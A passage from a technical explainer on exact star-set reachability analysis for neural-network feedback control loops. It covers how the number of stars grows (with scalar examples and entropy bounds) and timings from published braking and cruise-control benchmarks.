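Tracing α back also avoids running the loop in reverse, which Tran and colleagues describe in the braking study as generally intractable. To find the highest safe starting speed, they instead started from a safe set of initial states, then repeatedly raised the upper speed limit slightly and reran the forward analysis until the verdict became uncertain. Their safety condition is nonlinear, so it can't simply be added to a star's linear constraints, which is one obstacle to using the traceback directly. The traceback could still identify the part of the initial set that each suspicious piece came from.

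### Counting pieces and constraints

Let S(k) be the number of stars in the list for X(k), and let Lᵢ be the number of control stars that the controller produces from the i-th of them. Then

S(k+1) = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_{S(k)}.

The count starts from S(0) = 1, or from a larger number if the initial set is a union of stars. In the tank example, star 0 produces two control stars, so S(1) = 2. Star 1a produces two and star 1b produces one, so S(2) = 3. From then on, all levels are at or above the mark, so each star produces one successor and the count stays at three.

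The recursion is a sum rather than a product because Lᵢ depends on the star's position and size. A small star far from every cut passes through the network in one piece, while a neighbouring star may split into hundreds. Every state has a successor, so Lᵢ is at least 1 and the count cannot fall unless the analysis merges or deletes stars. To reach step K, the analysis has to pass a total of S(0) + S(1) + … + S(K−1) stars through the controller, which for three steps of the tank is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

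The pieces at step k correspond to subsets that partition the initial set, apart from shared boundaries, and each further split refines this partition. As sets of plant states, however, the pieces may overlap. Stars 2b and 2c both cover levels from 1 to 2, which star 2a also covers. Since the next level depends only on the current one, an analysis could delete 2b and 2c and still compute every later reachable set exactly. But it would first have to detect the overlap, and it would lose the traceback for all starting levels above −2. The algorithm doesn't check for overlap, so it carries all three stars forward.

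Constraints accumulate more slowly than stars. A new state star inherits all the constraints of its parent, plus one for each unstable ReLU on its path through the controller. The plant adds no constraints, and the number of predicate variables never changes. For an initial star with p constraints and a controller with N ReLU neurons, a star at step k has at most p + kN constraints. Testing that star against an unsafe set described by s inequalities requires solving one feasibility problem with at most p + kN + s constraints.

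The braking controller's two networks have about 160 neurons in total. After 30 control steps, a star that began with four constraints could therefore have about 4,800, all on two predicate variables. Few stars are likely to come near this limit, because most neurons are stable over a small star. Many inherited constraints also become redundant. Star 2a has the constraints α ≥ −4, α ≤ 4, α ≤ 0 and α ≤ −2, of which only the first and last matter. Removing redundant constraints would make later linear programs smaller, but finding them also requires solving linear programs.

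### Why a nonlinear plant breaks exactness

The joining step works because the plant applies one affine map to the state and the control input. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) defines the plant more generally, as any function from a state and a control vector to the next state. For most such functions, the image of a star is not a finite union of stars.

A plant with two state variables might leave x₁ unchanged and set x₂ to x₁². It then maps the segment of points (α, 0), with α between 0 and 1, to the curve (α, α²). No finite union of polytopes equals this curve. The smallest convex set containing the curve includes (0.5, 0.5), but the only reachable state with x₁ = 0.5 is (0.5, 0.25), so replacing the curve with this set over-approximates the reachable states.

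The exact star algorithm can also handle some plants that are not strictly linear, such as the systems Xiang and colleagues analysed, which switch between several pairs of matrices A and B. If the order of the switches is known in advance, the algorithm only has to use the right pair at each step. If the switch happens when the state crosses a flat boundary, the algorithm can cut stars at that boundary, much as it does at a ReLU, which increases the number of pieces.

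NNV also limits exact analysis to discrete time, because the states between time steps form a continuous sweep rather than a finite list of polytopes. For the cruise control study, Tran and colleagues made the plant linear by setting a small friction coefficient to zero, then converted the equations of motion to steps of 0.1 s, with the control input constant during each step. The resulting sets describe the simplified car only at the sampling instants.

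For nonlinear plants, NNV uses CORA, a separate toolbox for reachability analysis. As Tran and colleagues describe it, CORA divides each control period into smaller time steps, approximates the plant by a linear system on each one, and encloses the error of that approximation. The last set in the period goes to the controller. NNV can compute the controller's response to that set exactly, but the set already includes states the plant can't reach, so the analysis of the whole loop isn't exact. The NNV documentation page *Neural Network Control Systems* lists a maximum allowed error among the settings for the plant calculation.

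Other tools use integer programming instead. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replace the plant's nonlinear functions with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds. They encode the bounds and the network in one mixed-integer linear program, which optimises a linear expression with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Minimising and maximising each state variable gives a box around the next reachable set.

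Such a program keeps the state and the control input linked, which avoids the error in the tank example. But replacing the set with a box loses the link between the state variables, and doing this at every step can make the result very coarse. Both papers therefore encode two control steps in one program, which keeps the intermediate state as variables instead of reducing it to a box. Because these programs grow with every added step, *Polyhedral Enclosures* also traces which quantities depend on one another and leaves unneeded functions out of each program.

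## When the number of pieces grows exponentially and when it does not

With a linear plant and a ReLU controller, the exact algorithm needs no approximation, so its practical limit is the number of stars it must track. That number stopped at three in the tank example, but published descriptions suggest that most loops produce more. Xiang and colleagues warn that the number of polytopes rises rapidly with the number of steps and makes long intervals intractable. Tran and colleagues write in the braking study that the number of state sets "increases quickly over time". Neither paper gives a growth rate. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) calls the growth exponential for star sets, but in a remark about single networks and without a proof.

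### The premises of the exponential argument

The argument for exponential growth in a control loop needs four premises:

1. A star meets a switching boundary, where some neuron's input changes sign, and splits.
2. Its pieces meet a switching boundary again at later steps.
3. At every step, at least a fixed share s of all pieces does so.
4. The analysis never joins pieces.

Every split turns one piece into at least two, so if a fixed share s of the pieces splits at each step, S(k+1) ≥ (1 + s) S(k). Starting from one star, this gives S(k) ≥ (1 + s)ᵏ. If every piece splits, s is 1 and the count at least doubles at each step. If a tenth of the pieces split, there are at least 117 stars after 50 steps. If one in a hundred splits, the lower bound after 50 steps is still below two, so exponential growth can be harmless over a short horizon.

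The tank example shows how the first two premises can fail. If the starting levels lie between 1 and 4, the level never drops below the mark, and the analysis has only one star at every step. With the original range of −4 to 4, the half that starts above the mark never splits again.

The hardest premise to establish is that a fixed share of the pieces splits at each step. Without it, repeated splitting does not imply exponential growth. If exactly one piece splits in two at each step, the share of pieces that split falls as the list grows, and a single initial star becomes only 51 stars after 50 steps.

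The last premise concerns the program, not the loop. In the exact mode of Tran and colleagues' algorithm it holds by design.

### An upper bound for the closed loop

In the worst case that Tran and colleagues give for a single layer, every neuron splits every star. If this happens at every control step, a controller with one hidden layer of N neurons could produce 2ᵏᴺ stars over k steps, which is the simplest upper bound.

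The hyperplane arrangement bound improves on this. Suppose the plant has n state variables and the initial star has n predicate variables. At every step, each neuron's input is an affine function of those same variables, so it is zero on one hyperplane in their space. The N hyperplanes cut a star into at most R(N, n) parts. This holds for every star in the list, so S(k+1) ≤ R(N, n) S(k), and from one initial star

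S(k) ≤ R(N, n)ᵏ.

For 50 neurons and two state variables, the bound is 1,276 stars after one step, 1.6 million after two and 2.1 billion after three. The simpler bound is about 10⁴⁵ after three steps. If the controller receives only r independent measurements, r can replace the number of state variables n in the bound, because the hyperplanes are parallel to every direction in which the measurements do not change. With a single measurement, 50 neurons cut a star into at most 51 parts.

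For a fixed number of steps and state variables, this bound is polynomial in the number of neurons. It is exponential only in the number of steps. Similarly, *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) proves that if a linear plant has a controller that computes a maximum of minimums of affine functions, an algorithm can compute the exact reachable set one step ahead in time polynomial in the number of neurons.

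Control steps act like added depth. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, point out that applying a ReLU network T times is equivalent to applying one network made of T copies end to end. The same holds for a control loop, because neurons that stay on for all the states in question can carry the plant state past the controller unchanged. Fifty steps of a controller with one hidden layer therefore correspond to a network with 50 hidden layers. These layers all share the same weights, so the reassuring average piece counts for randomly initialised networks do not apply directly.

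Vincent and Schwager trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons to imitate a van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable system with a repeating cycle, in steps of a tenth of a second. They counted 248 affine regions for one step and 33,946 for ten. This is 137 times as many, but far fewer than 248¹⁰, which is about 10²⁴. They note that the number of feasible patterns for N neurons and n input variables is usually closer to Nⁿ than to 2ᴺ. Ten copies of the network have ten times as many neurons, so with two variables this rule gives about 100 times as many regions, close to the measured increase. But steady growth of 73% per step would give the same two counts, so they are not enough to tell whether the growth is polynomial or exponential.

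### Three loops with one neuron

Loops with one state variable and one neuron are small enough to work out completely. Write x′ for the next state. The first example, the folding loop, is

x′ = 2x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), starting from all x between 0 and 1.

The plant doubles the state, and the controller reduces the result only when the state is above 0.5. Below 0.5 the next state is 2x, which rises from 0 to 1. Above 0.5 it is 2 − 2x, which falls from 1 to 0. The initial star therefore splits into two stars that each cover the whole interval from 0 to 1. Both contain 0.5 in their interior, so both split at the next step, and each of the four resulting stars covers the whole interval again. After k steps there are 2ᵏ stars, even though the reachable set is the interval from 0 to 1 at every step. After 50 steps there are about 10¹⁵ stars, which would take up a petabyte at one byte per star.

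This is the same function as the earlier two-neuron layer, which produced 1,024 stars when stacked ten times. A control loop repeats its controller automatically, without a designer choosing to stack layers.

The shrinking loop is

x′ = 0.5x − 0.25·ReLU(x), starting from −1 to 1.

Negative states halve and positive states shrink to a quarter. The initial star splits at zero into one star from −0.5 to 0 and another from 0 to 0.25. Each touches zero only at an endpoint, and zero maps to itself, so neither star ever crosses zero. The number of stars therefore stays at two, even though the full reachable set has states on both sides of zero at every step.

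The drifting loop is

x′ = x + 0.1 + ReLU(x), starting from −1 to 1.

Negative states move up by 0.1 per step, and positive states double and then move up by 0.1. After the first step, one star covers −0.9 to 0.1 and the other covers 0.1 to 2.1. Only the lower star crosses zero, so in the second step it splits into stars that cover −0.8 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.3. Again, only the lower one can split. Each step adds one star until step 10, when the lowest star covers 0 to 0.1. The count then stays at eleven.

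| Steps | Folding loop | Shrinking loop | Drifting loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 11 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 2 | 11 |

The drifting loop's reachable set is large even though it consists of only eleven stars. Its highest state reaches 1,126.3 by step 10 because positive states more than double at each step. Both this loop and the folding loop can double the distance between two states, but in the drifting loop the stretched pieces move away from the boundary and do not return.

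### Why a monotone loop grows at most linearly

The drifting loop follows a general rule. Let the next state be f(x), where f is continuous and strictly monotone (always rising or always falling). Let M be the number of switching points, the values of x at which some neuron turns on or off. Starting from one interval, the exact analysis then has at most kM + 1 stars after k steps.

To prove this, we count the cuts in the initial interval. A cut made at control step j is at a starting state that reaches a switching point after exactly j steps. Applying a strictly monotone function j times gives another strictly monotone function, which takes each value at most once. Each of the M switching points therefore causes at most one cut at each step. Steps 0 to k − 1 cause at most kM cuts, which divide the interval into at most kM + 1 parts.

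The drifting loop reaches this bound for its first ten steps. For a controller with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, M is at most 50, so 50 control steps give at most 2,501 stars. The general bound for one state variable allows 51⁵⁰, or about 10⁸⁵. The smaller bound also holds if f has flat stretches, as it may when a controller saturates, because a star that shrinks to a single state cannot split.

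The condition is easy to check. On each piece of the controller the loop has a slope A + BKⱼC, and f is strictly monotone if these slopes are all positive or all negative. Monotonicity guarantees slow growth but is not necessary for it. The tank has slopes of 1 and −0.5, so its f is not monotone, yet its analysis never needs more than three stars.

### Stretching and folding

The same proof works for loops that are not monotone if it counts turning points. Let c(j) be the smallest number of intervals into which one can divide the initial interval so that the state after j steps only rises or only falls on each. Each switching point then causes at most c(j) cuts at step j, so

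S(k) ≤ 1 + M (c(0) + c(1) + … + c(k−1)).

In the other direction, the state after k steps is an affine function of the starting state on each star, so it cannot switch between rising and falling within a star. There are therefore at least as many stars as rising and falling stretches, or S(k) ≥ c(k). It follows from the two bounds that the number of stars grows exponentially if and only if the number of stretches does.

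Topological entropy measures this growth. *Expressivity of Neural Networks via Chaotic Itineraries beyond Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2021) describes it as the "bumpiness" of a mapping. In *Depth-Width Trade-offs for Neural Networks via Topological Entropy*, Bu, Zhang and Luo (2020) use a theorem from around 1980 for functions that map an interval into itself. By this theorem, log₂ c(k) / k approaches the entropy h as k grows. If a scalar loop starts from the whole of such an interval, its star count therefore multiplies by about 2ʰ per step in the long run, and zero entropy rules out exponential growth.

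Bu and colleagues calculate the entropy for a family that contains the folding loop. In control-loop form, the family is x′ = ax − 2a·ReLU(x − 0.5), with a between 0 and 2. Every member folds the interval at 0.5, and a sets how strongly it stretches the two halves. For a ≤ 1 the entropy is zero, and the analysis never needs more than two stars because no state exceeds 0.5 after the first step. For a above 1 the entropy is log₂ a, which at a = 1.5 means at least 600 million stars after 50 steps. The folding loop has a = 2, which gives the highest growth rate that any loop with a single neuron can reach.

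Folding alone therefore does not make the number of pieces grow exponentially, and the drifting loop shows that stretching alone does not either. A loop that does both can keep bringing large pieces back to the boundary. Bu and colleagues also prove that if one step multiplies distances by at most L, where L is at least 1, the entropy is at most log₂ L. No distance grows in the tank, so L can be 1 and the entropy is zero, even though the tank loop folds at the mark.

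Another test uses cycles. A continuous map of an interval into itself has positive entropy exactly when it has a cycle whose length is not a power of two. An example is

x′ = x + 1 − 3·ReLU(x − 2), starting from 1 to 3,

which takes 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 1. A star that covers 1 to 3 splits into one that covers 2 to 3 and another that covers 1 to 3. A star that covers only 2 to 3 does not split, and at the next step it covers 1 to 3. The counts are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before it. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) finds the same Fibonacci numbers when it counts how often repeated applications of such a map cross an interval. The share of stars that split settles near 62%, so the fixed-share premise holds with s of about 0.62. After 50 steps there are 33 billion stars.

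### More than one state variable

Real plants usually have several state variables, and no equally simple rule covers them. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) relates the complexity of an exact analysis to the total number of unstable ReLUs over all steps. That total depends on the initial set, the size of the network and the number of steps. If the total is U, there can be at most 2ᵁ pieces, but there can be far fewer. Over k steps, the folding loop and the shrinking loop both have U = k when the analysis tests the whole reachable set, but the folding loop produces 2ᵏ stars and the shrinking loop produces only two.

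Contraction can stop the splitting. Suppose every step shrinks all distances by at least 10%, and the loop has an equilibrium that does not lie on a switching boundary. Once all states are closer to the equilibrium than the nearest boundary is, no star can split. If the initial states are at most 100 times as far from the equilibrium as that boundary is, this takes at most 44 steps. The number of stars then stays constant, though it may already be very large.

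If the equilibrium lies on a switching boundary, splitting can continue even as the reachable set shrinks towards a point. For example, suppose a plant rotates a two-dimensional state by one radian per step and shrinks it by a tenth. The controller has one neuron, with input x₁ and an output weight of zero, and the initial set is a square centred on the origin. Traced back to the initial square, the boundary at each step is a new line through the centre. After k steps there are k such lines and 2k stars, so the number of stars grows linearly without limit. At step 50 there are 100 stars, although the square's sides are about half a per cent of their original length.

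A smaller initial set helps only to a limited extent when the loop stretches and folds. Starting the folding loop from an interval only 0.001 wide reduces the number of pieces after 50 steps from about 10¹⁵ to about 10¹², the same reduction as running ten fewer control steps. Dividing the original interval into 1,000 parts and analysing them separately does not reduce the total, because the parts together still contain all the pieces.

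A growth rate describes the long run, while a safety proof may need only a few dozen steps. Tran and colleagues carried the exact braking analysis through 50 steps, which rules out a doubling at every step but not a slower exponential. Over an unlimited horizon, even a small number of stars doesn't guarantee that the analysis can reach an answer. A single starting state never produces more than one star, yet *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a ReLU loop starting from one state eventually reaches a target.

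The closest counterpart to a monotone function in higher dimensions is a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse. A loop whose update map is a homeomorphism never sends two different states to the same next state. A map passes Vincent and Schwager's test for this property if, for each size r, the determinant of the upper-left r × r block of the region's matrix is nonzero and has the same sign in every affine region. Many of the networks they trained pass, although the training was not designed to ensure this. The learned oscillator is one of them, so the scalar rule appears to explain its modest growth.

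However, with two state variables a homeomorphism no longer guarantees slow growth. Consider the zigzag loop

x₁′ = 1.5 + 3x₁ − 6·ReLU(x₁) + x₂, x₂′ = 0.1x₁,

which starts from the segment with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ = 0. The map has a continuous inverse: x₂′ determines x₁, and x₁′ then determines x₂. (It fails the determinant test, which is sufficient but not necessary.) On the initial segment, the next value of x₁ is −1.5 at both ends and 1.5 in the middle. Each half of the segment therefore stretches into a new line that crosses the whole range from −1 to 1.

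The same happens to each new line. While x₁ stays between −1 and 1, x₂ stays between −0.1 and 0.1 and shifts the next x₁ by at most 0.1, too little to prevent the crossing. Every crossing line produces two more, so all 2ᵏ on/off sequences occur and the analysis stores 2ᵏ stars. The loop can bend the segment back and forth in the plane without making it touch itself, whereas a one-dimensional map that sends different states to different states cannot fold an interval.

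Entropy, which roughly measures how fast the number of distinguishable trajectories grows, remains informative in higher dimensions. If the loop keeps its states within a bounded region, a single piece can contain only a limited number of distinguishable trajectories, because the state at every step is an affine function of the starting state. So if the entropy is positive and the initial set covers that region, the number of stars must grow exponentially. The converse, that exponential growth implies positive entropy, is proved for scalar loops but does not automatically carry over to higher dimensions.

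We also cannot tell from the form of a loop which case applies. *Invariant graphs and dynamics* (2024) studies a family of continuous piecewise linear maps of the plane. It proves that entropy is zero when a parameter b is between −1 and −112/137 (about −0.818), and finds positive entropy once b reaches −55/68 (about −0.809), a change in b of about 1%.

### Three different counts

"The number of pieces" can refer to three quantities. The first is the number of feasible activation histories, where a history records whether each neuron was on or off at every control step so far. This number depends on the loop and the initial set. The second is the number of stars stored, which also depends on the program. It equals the number of feasible histories if the program keeps one star for each, exceeds it if empty stars remain in the list, and can fall below it if the program deletes or merges stars.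 The third is the number of convex pieces needed to describe the reachable set, which depends only on the shape of that set.

In a scalar loop that starts from an interval, one convex piece is always enough, because a continuous function maps an interval to an interval. The folding loop has 2ᵏ feasible histories and stores 2ᵏ stars, but all of them describe the same interval. As with the overlapping stars of the tank, a program could delete one of the two stars after the first step without changing any later reachable set. If it did this at every step, it would never store more than two stars. The number of stars in this loop therefore grows exponentially only because the analysis never joins pieces.

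Dropping that premise would not help for the zigzag loop. Each split leaves a bend in the curve. The state at the bend then moves to ever larger negative values of x₁ and never meets the boundary again, so no later step can straighten the bend. The curve never crosses itself, and no convex piece can extend past a bend. After k steps the reachable set consists of 2ᵏ straight segments, each of which needs its own piece. All three counts are equal, and no exact method that lists convex pieces can avoid the growth.

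Research on linear regions contains similar distinctions. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions in use and shows that they can give different counts. In one example, a network with two inputs has seven activation regions, which are sets of inputs that share one activation pattern. Five are full-dimensional, and the others are lines or points. The star method stores one star for each full-dimensional region, because it cuts a star only if a neuron's input takes both signs over that star. Four convex regions are enough to divide the plane so that the output is affine on each, and the network computes only three different affine functions.

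All six definitions count regions of the input space, so they don't measure how much the resulting states overlap. After k steps of the folding loop, each definition gives 2ᵏ regions because every region has its own affine function, but all of these regions map onto the same interval. So a high count does not prove that the reachable set is complicated. A low count guarantees few stars only if the definition counts activation regions. The four definitions that depend only on the computed function can miss splits. For example, k steps of the rotating plant amount to a single linear function, so these definitions give one region, while the analysis stores 2k stars.

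A set that needs many convex pieces may still have a short description. Ortiz and colleagues use hybrid zonotopes, which combine continuous and binary variables. A hybrid zonotope with b binary variables can represent up to 2ᵇ convex sets, and each control step adds one binary variable per neuron. For the zigzag loop, 50 binary variables are enough to describe all 10¹⁵ segments at step 50.

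## What has been measured on braking and cruise control benchmarks

Only measurement can show how fast the number of star sets grows under a trained controller. For the braking car, Tran and colleagues timed the exact analysis and a version that needs less computation, which merges all the star sets after every control step.

### The braking experiment

Tran and colleagues trained the braking network in CARLA, a driving simulator, using deep deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method. In each of 1,000 episodes, the car reached a random speed between 90 and 100 km/h, then had to stop for an obstacle about 100 m ahead. The reward penalised collisions according to their force and also penalised stopping more than 5 m short of the obstacle. In one test run with the trained network, the car started 97.3 m from the obstacle at 25.55 m/s and stopped 1.88 m from it after 128 control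 steps.

The last neuron of the braking network limits its output to between 0 and 1, so it can split a star into three. Tran and colleagues fitted the linear plant model to the simulated car, then checked it against simulator runs from the same starting states.

The timed analysis covered 50 control steps, or 3.3 seconds, from the 0.5 m by 0.3 m/s starting rectangle given earlier. It ran on a four-core 2.6 GHz Intel Core i7 with 32 GiB of memory. Fifty steps is more than the roughly 30 needed for a safety proof at this speed, but less than half of the 128 the car took to stop.

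The merged version replaces the pieces after each step with their interval hull, the smallest box that contains them, so a single star enters the controller every time. The last two columns of the table give the extra time in each row divided by the extra steps.

| Steps | Exact (s) | Merged (s) | Exact, per added step (s) | Merged, per added step (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.47 | 10.07 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
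| 10 | 32.24 | 21.09 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 162.95 | 42.86 | 13.1 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 400.13 | 63.98 | 23.7 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 532.10 | 83.30 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 831.00 | 104.44 | 29.9 | 2.1 |

The merged version took about ten times as long to compute ten times as many steps, while the exact version took about 67 times as long. If time grows as a power of the number of steps, the exponent for the exact version is about 1.8, so its growth is close to quadratic.

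Exponential growth fits the exact analysis times less well than quadratic growth. Going from 10 to 20 steps multiplied the time by 5.1, and the next three increases of ten steps multiplied it by 2.5, 1.3 and 1.6. Quadratic growth would give factors of 4, 2.3, 1.8 and 1.6, while exponential growth with the same 67-fold increase would give about 2.5 every time.

Computing all 128 steps of the test run would take about an hour and a half if the time grows quadratically from the 50-step figure, but two weeks if it grows exponentially. However, the first 50 steps can't rule out faster splitting later, for instance when the car has almost stopped.

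If every star took the same time to pass through the controller, a total time that grows quadratically would mean that the number of stars grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it does in the first ten steps of the drifting loop.

### Running time and the number of stars

Some stars take longer to process than others, so computation time is only a rough measure of how many there are. Tran and colleagues plot the number of stars and say it grows over time, but they give no values in the text or tables.

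Between steps 30 and 40, the exact analysis took 13.2 s per step, down from 23.7 s per step over the previous ten. The number of stars cannot have fallen, so either the stars took less time to process or the computer's speed varied between runs. Smaller stars need fewer linear programs, although each program is slower for stars with many constraints.

For networks analyzed without a control loop, analysis time is roughly proportional to the number of stars. In the extended version of the NNV paper, Tran and colleagues list exact analysis times for the 45 ACAS Xu networks on property φ₃, along with what appears to be the number of output stars. For network N1_7 this number is 500, which matches the number of output sets that Tran, Choi and colleagues report in *StarV* for the same network and property. All the networks with more than 1,000 stars took about 3 to 6 milliseconds per star, although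 their counts ranged from 1,034 to 70,631.

That rate of 3 to 6 milliseconds per star does not transfer to the braking loop, where the merged version spent 2.1 s on each step with a single box. At 2.1 s per star, the 29.9 s per step at the end of the exact run corresponds to about 14 stars entering the controller, while 3 to 6 milliseconds per star would imply between 5,000 and 10,000. The timings are therefore better evidence of how the number of stars grew than of the number itself.

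### How much accuracy merging cost

Tran and colleagues compared the merged version's lower and upper bounds on distance and velocity with the exact bounds and took the largest difference as the error. They describe this error as almost zero for the first 45 steps and very small for the last five. Over the 50 steps, merging gave nearly the same ranges as the exact analysis in about an eighth of the time.

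This error measure is lenient because a set's interval hull has, by definition, the same ranges as the set itself. If the reachable states lie along a thin diagonal, their interval hull may consist mostly of unreachable states and still have an error of zero. These unreachable states add to the error only if they pass through the loop and widen a later range. In the braking loop, they evidently widened later ranges very little.

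The safety verdict depended only on the ranges, because they alone determined the bounds on the inverse time to collision. Tran and colleagues concluded that the car is safe for 60 steps from the small starting rectangle.

They then searched for the highest safe starting speed in nine distance ranges, each 10 m wide, with a horizon of 50 steps. They found 4 m/s for distances between 10 and 20 m, 15 m/s between 50 and 60 m, and 26 m/s between 90 and 100 m. They estimate that full braking from v m/s takes v²/25 m, so a car 10 m from the obstacle could in principle stop from almost 16 m/s. Because the search stops at the first uncertain verdict, it doesn't show how much of this gap comes from the controller and how much from the cautious test.

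The timings are for one small rectangle of starting conditions. It would take about 19,000 such rectangles to cover all the conditions from which full braking could prevent a collision, for distances from 10 to 100 m and speeds up to 35 m/s. If each exact analysis took 831 s, one computer would need six months.

### Cruise control with a linear plant

The cruise control plant has six state variables: the position, velocity and acceleration of the leading car and of the following car. In the 2020 study, Tran and colleagues paired it with a controller that has five layers of 20 ReLU neurons. The following car's target speed is 30 m/s when the road is clear. The analysis starts when the leading car brakes with a commanded acceleration of −5 m/s².

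At that moment the leading car is between 90 and 92 m along the road and the following car between 30 and 31 m, so the gap is 59 to 62 m. The following car travels at 30 to 30.5 m/s. The required safe distance is 10 m plus 1.4 seconds of travel, or 52 to 52.7 m, so the margin is at least 6 m. Tran and colleagues divided the leading car's starting speed into six ranges of 1 m/s and analysed each over 50 steps.

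| Leading car's speed (m/s) | Linear plant | Time (s) | Nonlinear plant | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 30 | safe | 9.60 | unsafe | 346.62 |
| 28 to 29 | safe | 9.45 | unsafe | 277.50 |
| 27 to 28 | safe | 9.82 | unsafe | 289.70 |
| 26 to 27 | unsafe | 17.80 | unsafe | 315.60 |
| 25 to 26 | unsafe | 19.24 | unsafe | 305.56 |
| 24 to 25 | unsafe | 18.12 | unsafe | 372.00 |

All these results come from the over-approximate method, which reduces the reachable set to a single box after every step. The unsafe verdicts are based on simulated runs that broke the safety rule. These extra simulations probably explain why the unsafe cases took about twice as long as the safe ones for the linear plant.

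The nonlinear plant differs from the linear model only by a small friction term, yet the controller, which was trained on the linear model, failed in every speed range. Tran and colleagues conclude that a controller trained on simulation data may not work in the real system. An exact analysis of the linear model would have the same limitation, since its guarantee covers only that model.

Tran and colleagues say only that splits in the cruise control controller make the number of stars in the exact method increase quickly over time. They cite the braking study for this claim and give neither times nor star counts for the exact method on cruise control, so the claim is not a second measurement.

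The near-quadratic time in the braking study may not carry over to cruise control, where the starting set varies in four quantities (the positions and speeds of both cars) instead of two. By the hyperplane arrangement bound, a layer of 20 neurons can cut a four-dimensional star into at most 6,196 parts, compared with at most 211 for a two-dimensional star.

### The earlier cruise control table

The braking paper has its own cruise control table, which is easy to confuse with the 2020 results. The table covers only the nonlinear plant, so NNV sends a single over-approximate star back to the controller after each step, and the number of stars can't build up.

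The scenario is also gentler. The leading car starts at least 79 m ahead, moves faster at the start, at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and brakes with a commanded acceleration of −2 m/s². Tran and colleagues tested four controllers on ten 2 m ranges of the leading car's starting position, between 90 and 110 m.

| Controller | Neurons | Proved safe from | Time per range (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 20 | 60 | 92 m | 210 to 265 |
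| 5 layers of 20 | 100 | 90 m | 289 to 360 |
| 7 layers of 20 | 140 | 96 m | 393 to 598 |
| 10 layers of 20 | 200 | 100 m | 1,762 to 3,852 |

For starting positions below those in the third column, the verdict was "uncertain". Simulations showed no violation for any starting position between 70 and 110 m, so over-approximation may have caused these verdicts. The five-layer controller was safe throughout. This does not contradict the 2020 failures, which occurred with harder braking and a smaller gap.

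For the range from 108 to 110 m, going from 140 to 200 neurons increased the time from 398 to 1,762 s, more than fourfold. Splitting inside the controller could explain this even though the analysis starts each step with one star. But the table doesn't give star counts, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from additional splits rather than from processing a larger network.

Tran and colleagues also compare these times with results for other tools, including one based on satisfiability modulo convex programming that is also exact for discrete-time linear plants. Like the star method, it had trouble with small controllers. They report that it usually hit a one-hour limit when no counterexample existed, and that it verified only three of 17 controllers, with 22, 32 and 82 neurons.

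### StarV

The most recent timings come from StarV, a Python tool that researchers at the University of Florida and Toyota released in 2025. StarV can assign the predicate variables of a star a Gaussian distribution cut off at chosen limits. When it does, it computes the probability that a property holds rather than returning "safe" or "unsafe".

Tran and colleagues ran StarV on a cruise control system from the annual ARCH competition, which compares verification tools on shared benchmarks. The controller again has five layers of 20 neurons. StarV took 1.77 s for 10 steps, 5.89 s for 20, 9.14 s for 30 and 29.02 s for 50. NeuroSymbolic, a method that turns the property and the loop into one large network and analyses that, took 8 to 15 times as long.

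From 10 to 50 steps, StarV's time grew by a factor of 16, or roughly as the number of steps to the power 1.7. In the braking study, the exact time grew by a factor of 26 over the same range. Both growth rates are close to quadratic or lower. StarV's times also include checking the property, so they are an even looser proxy for the number of stars.

It is also unclear whether these runs were exact. StarV has an exact mode and a faster mode that discards stars whose probability falls below a threshold. Tran and colleagues do not report the threshold they used or any star counts for cruise control. The lower and upper bounds on the probability are both 0.9512 at every horizon, as expected from an exact run.

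However, equal bounds don't prove that no stars were discarded. In the same paper, StarV analysed the ACAS Xu network N1_9 on property φ₄ with and without discarding. Discarding cut the number of output sets from 471 to 142, yet both bounds stayed at 0.989244. If the discarded stars carry very little probability or lie entirely on the safe side, the printed bounds stay the same.

The figure of 0.9512 probably provides little information about the controller. NeuroSymbolic found that every starting state satisfies the property, so the probability of satisfying it is the probability of the starting set. Four independent Gaussian variables all fall within 2.5 standard deviations of their means with probability 0.9512, which would fit a starting set in which the positions and speeds of the two cars vary.

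*ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (slides, Tran 2025) gives cruise control results for a different property, that the cars come too close at some point and stay too close for the next five steps. The lower and upper bounds on the probability of this are 3.37 × 10⁻⁹ and 3.41 × 10⁻⁹ for a window of 10 steps, 0.01902 and 0.01907 for 20, and 0.0121 and 0.0125 for 30. Here the bounds differ, so these runs only estimated the probability. The gap could come from discarded stars or from the way StarV combined the probabilities of overlapping sets.

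The last two results also conflict. An event that happens within 20 steps also happens within 30, so its probability can't fall as the window grows. Unless the runs used different settings, at least one of the two intervals is wrong.

### The underwater vehicle

In *Case Study*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues applied NNV to a larger loop, in which an unmanned underwater vehicle inspects a pipeline and has to steer round an obstacle. The controller receives the distance to the obstacle and the closest distance at which the vehicle would pass it. The researchers fitted the linear plant model to data from a simulator, and its eight state variables have no direct physical meaning.

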